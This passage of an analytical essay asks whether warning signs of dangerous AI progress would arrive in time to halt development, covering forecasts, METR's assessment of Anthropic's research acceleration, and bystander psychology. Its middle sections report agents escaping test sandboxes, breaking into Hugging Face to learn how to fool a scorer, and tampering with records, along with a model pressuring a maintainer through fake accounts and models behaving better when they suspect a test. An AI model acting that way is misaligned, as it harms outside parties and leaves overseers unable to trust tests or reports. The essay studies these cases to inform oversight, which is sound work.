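None of these measures shows what level is dangerous. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed approaching that problem by identifying "canaries", milestones whose arrival would signal that much more progress was likely to follow.

Their method starts with an outcome people care about, such as AI that can do most human work. Researchers ask a range of experts which abilities AI still needs to get there. The experts then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it would make several others easier. In their example, one candidate was flexible memory, the ability to store useful information and apply it to new tasks.

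A few milestones chosen by experts are more useful for deciding when to halt than a long list of benchmarks, because they focus attention on the results that should change people's minds. The experts also have to explain why each milestone matters, so others can check their reasoning, as they could with the chemists' theory of ozone loss.

But a map of arrows does not show how much time separates the events. Coal miners could rely on canaries because carbon monoxide overcomes small animals sooner than people, and physiologists had measured how much sooner. AI research has never been fully automated, so nobody can say whether a canary would appear three years or three weeks beforehand. AI may also reach that point by a route the experts did not draw.

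An obvious candidate today is the first AI-designed evaluation that METR's researchers find useful. It would show that AI can do research that computers cannot easily grade. But if experts are wrong about which kinds of research will be automated first, most AI research might already be automated by then.

### How late have the forecasters been?

Asking experts for a date could avoid some of these problems, but even experts who follow AI closely have recently underestimated its progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By 5 March she expected more than 100. At the recent pace, the horizon takes about seven months to grow from 24 hours to 100, so in seven weeks she had brought her forecast forward by at least seven months. She had studied the data closely and had allowed for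 the possibility that progress was speeding up.

Forecasters changed their minds again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows this question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz complains that many people should have revised their forecast dates months earlier, because the labs had been describing the same acceleration. That is a little unfair to the forecasters, since labs have reasons to exaggerate. Still, some experts waited for an independent report before they believed a warning, and the report took 11 weeks to prepare.

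A few underestimates do not prove that the next forecasts will also be too low. Forecasters may overcorrect, and progress on benchmarks may slow. Predicting a benchmark score is also different from predicting when it will be too late to halt. Still, anyone who plans to stop a year before experts expect trouble should allow for it coming several months earlier than they expect.

### Rough lead times

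The lead times below run from the latest figure until AI does nearly all AI research. That moment is a stand-in for the point of no return, which could come earlier, especially if political support for a halt runs out first.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Who sees it, and when | Rough lead time | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | The lab first, others when it publishes | 5 to 15 months | Share measured by the company; lead time guessed from two figures |
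| Time horizon | At least 16 hours for Mythos Preview | Everyone, some time after release | At most 7 to 9 months if 80-hour tasks are enough, 21 to 28 if it takes 2,000-hour tasks | Horizon and doubling time measured; dangerous length guessed |
| Research judgement | No AI-designed evaluation that METR's researchers found useful, November 2026 | Everyone, once METR publishes | Unknown | Usefulness judged by METR's researchers; link to automation guessed |
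| Pretraining loss | Falling about 7 times faster since February 2026 | The lab during training, outsiders nine months later | Perhaps a few months before a stronger model; unknown for automation | Loss measured; lead time guessed |
| Computing capacity | Enough at OpenAI for roughly 20 million AI researchers | Largely visible from outside | A year or more for larger data centres; possibly none for a software explosion | Construction observable; number of researchers a rough estimate |
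| Chip rental prices | Up 30% in four months, spring 2026 | Everyone, almost at once | Unknown | Price measured; link to automation guessed |
| Canaries | No agreed list | Depends on the milestone | Unknown | Guessed |
| Expert forecasts | Revised earlier in November 2026 | Everyone | Unknown; Cotra's January forecast was about 7 months too late by her own revised estimate | Delay estimated from a revised forecast |

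## Can the behaviour of AI systems give warning?

Time horizons and training losses show how capable AI is becoming, but not whether it will do what people want. For that, people can look at how AI systems behave. If a model lies, cheats or breaks into computers while it is still too weak to do lasting damage, they might learn of the danger in time. Supporters of the wait-and-see strategy could reasonably wait for such a sign.

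### The hope for a warning shot

A warning shot is a limited harmful incident that could persuade people of a larger danger. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal (2024) define a convincing warning shot as one that leaves more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development, and they doubt that one would come early enough. Since the point of no return may pass unnoticed, an incident would have to be bad enough to change minds and early enough to leave time to stop, and perhaps no incident will be both.

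They mention a researcher who, when asked what would be convincing, answered that an AI would have to take control of a data centre, which they think would probably be too late. They also cite a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The question that most divided the two sides was whether an evaluation group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even that discovery would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. Under the halt rule, someone who puts the chance at 1% should halt only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a needless halt.

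One researcher's answer is weak evidence, and several smaller incidents might together persuade people whom a single incident would not. But people may also learn the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity would already have lost by the time it faced a rogue superintelligence, so a warning shot would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. If terrorists used such an AI to make a biological weapon, labs could respond that they must hurry to build better defences.

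### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. But agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained some internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do.

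OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

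The agents had found a way to cheat on the test within hours, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to disqualify them if it noticed. Their most common reason for joining the break-in at another company was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, though the investigators rarely found signs that they wanted to deceive people.

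A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Most of its 17,600 actions failed. The employee is probably right about the motive, but that isn't very reassuring. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a company, and hundreds of them did so anyway because it seemed useful for passing a test.

### Six weeks of early signs

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble before the break-in.

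| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and close the gaps |
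| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |

Someone at OpenAI saw the forbidden behaviour about six weeks before the break-in, which was more than enough time to act because a lab can stop its own test very quickly. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp how important the message board was in early July. They believed they had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

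Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. A large lab probably gets many alerts that reveal no real problem, and nobody has published how many. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Outsiders had some warning too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during those months. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think they could make one hard to shut down, but expected that to become more plausible within months. This was a good forecast of the kind of trouble to expect, though it gave no date.

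Other labs then searched their own records. Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into real companies' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a setup error had left it connected to the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

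The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can finish doubles twice in that time, so a lab that takes that long to discover misbehaviour is learning about models much weaker than its current ones.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes what happened to poor security and to its models' tendencies to rationalise and to accept harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models. Tests had therefore revealed the problem, but had not shown that it would soon affect real companies.

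Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, gives some grounds for hope. He notes that current AI systems still seem bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it still took two and a half hours to stop the run.

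### What changed after the incident

OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its tests, closer monitoring, changes to training and a central team to handle incidents. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. She adds that the incidents and faster AI progress persuaded a number of researchers and company leaders that development should slow down soon. METR's president testified at a US Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

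The incident was not a convincing warning shot by Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal's definition, since there is no sign that most policymakers wanted to stop AI development. But that definition is demanding, and the incident did slow some training, which is more than most test results have led to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, internet access for a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting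 it. The attempt caused no real harm. AISI paused its riskiest security tests and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Does it matter if a model thinks it is being tested?

AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

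Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look worse or better behaved than it is. It may do things in a hacking exercise that it would avoid if it believed the people involved were real, and it may behave better than usual in a test of its honesty or obedience. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the second problem and reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

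### Safer models or less informative tests?

Anthropic's newer models do much better than Mythos 5 on one important test. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

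Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how far better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. It may mean that Anthropic found a serious fault and trained most of it out. It may also mean that the newer models learned to behave well when they suspect a test, in which case nobody knows how they behave otherwise.

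The low rate cannot by itself distinguish a model that is safe nearly everywhere from one that is dangerous whenever it thinks nobody is checking. As a rough illustration, suppose a model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. If it left the sandbox in 78% of the remaining cases, its overall rate would be only 3.1%. This is an extreme case that combines figures from two different tests and treats considering that something might be a test as believing that it is one.

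The comparison with Opus 5.5 favours the hopeful reading. Opus 5.5 expressed less suspicion that it was being tested, but it left the sandbox almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2. If suspicion were the main reason for Mythos 5.2's good behaviour, Opus 5.5 should probably have left it more often. This isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

A separate AISI experiment points the other way. Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Multiplying that 45% by the 36% of runs in which it tried gives unnoticed escapes in about 16% of all runs. That is slightly more than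 any earlier model achieved, even if the earlier models never refused, so the new model's greater skill roughly offset its greater reluctance. The monitor did catch nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Why failed tests are still useful

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model would pass a test 97% of the time, and a dangerous one would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to 27%. If it passes, the chance falls only to 9.3%.

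A lab learns something important if its model attacks people in a test, but it may learn almost nothing if the model passes, however many tests of the same kind it runs. This is a problem for the wait-and-see strategy, under which labs continue development as long as they see no alarming results.

### How could researchers tell the difference?

Researchers could compare the same model in tests and in ordinary work. If 96% of its everyday tasks also produce remarks about possibly being tested, the remarks may be a habit with little effect on its behaviour. If the remarks appear mainly in tests, and the model behaves worse outside tests, the low rate of misbehaviour in the sandbox is misleading. But everyday work rarely offers the temptations that Anthropic built into its sandbox, so researchers would need a lot of data.

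Researchers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that the situation is a test. If misbehaviour rises as tests become harder to distinguish from real work, the less hopeful reading is probably right. They could also try to suppress the network's internal representation of a test and see whether behaviour gets worse.

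A third kind of evidence would come from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in an incident and search their training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could help show whether a model had learned restraint in general or only how to pass a particular kind of test. Cotra says that outsiders currently find it hard to tell which.

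These checks may become harder. Researchers mostly learn about a model's suspicions from the reasoning it writes down, and newer models need to write less. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. If the next model's written reasoning shows less suspicion, the model may suspect less, or it may leave more of its reasoning unwritten. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) says that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

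### METR's judgement in October

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

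METR reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they thought the main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They said the report fell far short of what anyone would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

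The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

METR's reason for agreeing with the "low" risk rating matters more for deciding when to halt than the rating itself. If models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do much damage, that protection shrinks as they become more capable. The lab then has to rely on its tests to show when the risk is no longer low, and METR doubts that they would.

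## How clearly could anyone see AI research accelerating in 2026?

Anthropic had written down in advance a threshold for one danger, runaway progress in AI research. The threshold was meant as a warning, to be reached well before any disaster. In 2026 Anthropic, METR and a number of outsiders tried to work out whether it had been reached. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether people can recognise when a threshold they have already set is reached.

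### The wording of the line

The line is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that Anthropic (2023) has revised many times since it first published them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses the line when two things are true:

1. Its AI is improving, or it expects its AI to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to AI research.
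2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

An earlier, less clear version referred to compressing two years of AI progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI as a whole was improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. The distinction matters a lot because the company's researchers had said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. If they were right, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold under the second reading.

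In February, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold for automated research. It admitted that such a crossing was already getting harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

### Two versions of the August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. It said in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company also said it was less confident of this than before, because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with its models.

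The report's figures for Model 2 suggest a routine improvement on one measure and a large step towards automated research on another. Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily, but the company did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On Anthropic's index of overall ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts at about a month of progress. On a test of finding the root cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The company thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

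METR also read a private version of the report, which was more doubtful. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

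The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, since the figure was 1.97. But a reader could easily take it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

More hints followed in the autumn. Mowshowitz points to the system cards, the technical documents Anthropic publishes with its models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5, in late September, and about 1.7 times in the card for a smaller Haiku model. Then, in the first week of November, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies tend to list every conceivable problem in such filings, so the phrase may partly be legal caution.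 Still, it went further than anything Anthropic had said publicly in August.

### What METR found

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR was not paid for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team worked from internal records and interviews and did not try out any unreleased models.

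METR published two documents on 5 November. In the first, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

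| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, since nobody can say exactly how much harder one benchmark is than another. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

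METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would be a reason to doubt the estimate of 1.9.

Even taken at face value, a central estimate of 1.9 makes it slightly more likely than not that the pace had not doubled. METR's judgement of about two also relied on evidence that is not public.

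The second condition of the threshold concerns the cause of the increase. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. This case seems to meet the threshold in Cotra's summary of the policy, which requires that the overall pace double and that AI plausibly be the reason. But the August report describes the threshold as a doubling "attributable to automation of AI R&D", which a strict reader could take to mean that AI must account for all of the increase.

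In its other document, METR reviewed what the August report said about automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July. Cotra went further the next day and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

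### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, much bigger than the Hugging Face break-in. She argues that a doubled pace of progress means AI is making researchers far more than twice as fast.

First, a model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how well the software uses that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better software has to supply all the extra progress. Suppose software used to supply a share s of progress. To double the total, it has to improve faster by a factor of

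1 + 1/s

Software must now improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Second, researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments need computing power. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress grows with the square root of each. To speed up software progress by her range of 2 to 3 times without extra computing power, the lab needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.

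Third, a lab that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones faster, so after several months researchers need even more help from AI to keep up the higher pace. Cotra's best guess is that they now need to be about ten times as fast.

She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

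The result depends heavily on the inputs and the model. If software used to supply half of progress, METR's range of unsurprising speed-ups, from 1.3 to 3 times, implies between 2.6 and 25 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments is twice as important as labour, doubling the pace of progress takes 27 times as much labour instead of nine, but if labour is twice as important, it takes only about five times as much. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially more or less than ten.

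She finds some support in Anthropic's informal Slack polls, where staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, partly because people voted with emoji. Staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times faster, while an outside estimate was 1.6 times. If they overestimated by the same factor in October, the actual speedup would be about five times, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 but well short of ten.

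Cotra says that if the help from AI keeps growing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require AI's help to grow faster than discoveries become harder, and nobody has settled whether it will.

### Was it a jump, or hiring, or the benchmarks?

The simplest objection is that progress jumped once instead of speeding up. Mythos Preview was much better than the Opus models before it, and a single jump can look like a faster trend if someone draws a straight line through it. Anthropic did not think AI had caused the jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, but he thinks the scores of newer internal models rule this out.

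dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a mixture also fits quite well. In that version, Mythos brings a one-time jump, and afterwards progress is about 1.6 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that METR is right about the present pace, but that it was more like 1.5 for much of 2026. If so, Anthropic had probably not crossed the line in July but may have done so by November, and METR and Cotra could both be roughly right about the present while METR's suggestion about July is wrong.

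Hiring could also explain part of the acceleration. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it probably the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. More staff would raise the pace without bringing the company closer to automated research, which is why the threshold has its second condition.

The benchmarks may also be misleading. Labs train their models with benchmarks in mind, and people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. dprkay points out that an index built from such benchmarks could tend to produce straight lines whatever the models are really like. The index also measures tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade, so it is weaker evidence about the more open-ended parts of research.

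The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI was helping much. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If METR's comparison period was unusually slow, the ratio is too high. But AI was probably already helping a little by 2025, which would make the ratio too low. An alarm based on a ratio needs an agreed baseline, and Anthropic's policy describes one without giving a number.

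None of these objections rules out that progress sped up. I put more weight on the jump than on the other objections, because it fits the published data nearly as well as METR's account does and changes the date of the crossing by months.

### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's report. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but much of the evidence it had to leave out was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

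Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, especially for someone who wants AI progress to slow down. It also means that labs have the most reason to hide the evidence that would be most useful for judging the acceleration.

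Outsiders' lack of information about unreleased models matters as much as the missing text. Staff can use a new model for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. METR therefore dated each model on its timeline by when most Anthropic employees could use it. An outsider who counted only public releases would have had an older and shorter record.

### A delay of sixteen weeks

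If Anthropic crossed the line by 15 July, the public first heard that this was plausible 113 days later, on 5 November. METR's access began 28 days after 15 July, its assessment took 78 days, and it published a week after the assessment ended.

Sixteen weeks is quick for an investigation of this kind, but at the recent rate, the length of task that AI can finish would have doubled in that time. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its old pace, it made progress while the public waited that would previously have taken more than seven months.

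Anthropic had already written in the private version of its August report that it might have passed a factor of two. Publishing that sentence would have cut the delay from 113 days to 30.

Nobody can measure a change of pace on the day it happens, so some delay was unavoidable. If new models arrive at a steady rate, the error in a measured trend is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power 1.5. From about a year of scores after October 2025, METR estimated that the pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With the nine months of scores available by mid-July, the same estimate would have had an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3.3. With six months, the interval would have started below 1, so the scores would have been compatible with no acceleration. In July, someone with every score in the index could therefore have been fairly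 confident that the pace had risen, but not that it had doubled.

Crossing a lower alarm level would have been easier to recognise. The interval in METR's main analysis starts at 1.5, so the company had fairly clearly passed that level by October. But even this would be doubtful under a few of the other assumptions, and an alarm set lower would also go off more often for harmless reasons, such as a burst of hiring.

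### How far is the line from a point of no return?

Crossing the line does not mean it is too late to stop. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of a doubling as "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized". The company mainly fears a year in which AI research speeds itself up so much that the combined effect of computing power and software grows by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion.

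As a rough example, suppose this combined measure used to grow tenfold a year. It would grow 100-fold a year at twice the old pace, 1,000-fold at three times, and 10-billion-fold at ten times. The bottom of Anthropic's feared range would then be not very far beyond the alarm, and METR would not have found a pace of three times surprising. If the measure used to grow only fivefold a year, the pace would have to more than quadruple to reach 1,000-fold.

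If the pace doubles and stays there, the company would make two years of progress every year, but its progress would not keep accelerating. To tell this apart from runaway acceleration, people have to watch whether the pace keeps rising, which takes more data after the alarm.

They may not have long. On Ho and Whitfill's average estimates, a fully automated lab would take less than eight months to go from two to ten times its starting pace, so a sixteen-week delay would use up almost half of that time. People still do much of Anthropic's research, so the real interval is probably longer. But if a government needed a year to arrange a halt and started only after this alarm, it would be relying on that extra time without knowing how much there is.

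## Would a recognised warning lead anyone to stop?

By November 2026 Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold it had set for itself, and it kept training models. This broke no promise, because the threshold did not require it to stop. But people can also see a warning and do nothing, as Canada's fisheries minister did when scientists told him to cut the cod quota. Psychologists and economists have studied why this happens in laboratory experiments.

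### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If students in these groups had each been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

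In 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people were treating AI the same way. The students tried to look calm while they checked how the others were reacting, so each of them saw only calm people. On his account, a fire alarm works mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire, but people find it easier to act on the alarm.

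Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never have such an alarm. After each advance, somebody can say that the task was easier than people had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Experts are often surprised too. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he was flying. So Yudkowsky expected the evidence to stay open to argument until AGI existed.

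He also had a test for people who want to wait. If aliens were due to land in thirty years and somebody proposed doing nothing yet, others would ask for a schedule of what to start and when. Without one, that person would just be procrastinating. One could likewise ask someone who wants to halt AI later which signal they are waiting for and what they will do when it arrives.

### Do people need a fire alarm?

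Grace (2021) agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She also mentioned a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though she was unsure how well the evidence supports that explanation.

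In her view, groups usually respond to danger by gradual escalation. Someone mentions a smell, someone else takes it a little more seriously, and eventually one person risks embarrassment and leaves, which makes leaving easier for the next person. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She also wonders whether the groups in these experiments were the ones making a mistake, since there was never a real fire and people on their own may overreact. Most students who stayed said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was harmless. Several blamed the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

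Grace's account fits what has happened since. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 about the need to be able to slow down, although no single event had made it safe for all of them to speak. Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would remain open to dispute. People still disagree, for example, about how to read METR's study of Anthropic's progress.

Gradual escalation may still be too slow, and Grace admits that it does not look obviously adequate. She also points out that a fear can become associated with one political side, which makes people on the other side embarrassed to express it.

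### Groups that know where the threshold is

People who agree about a danger may still want someone else to pay to avoid it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) studied this with 500 students in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold at random after they had paid. Before playing, everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

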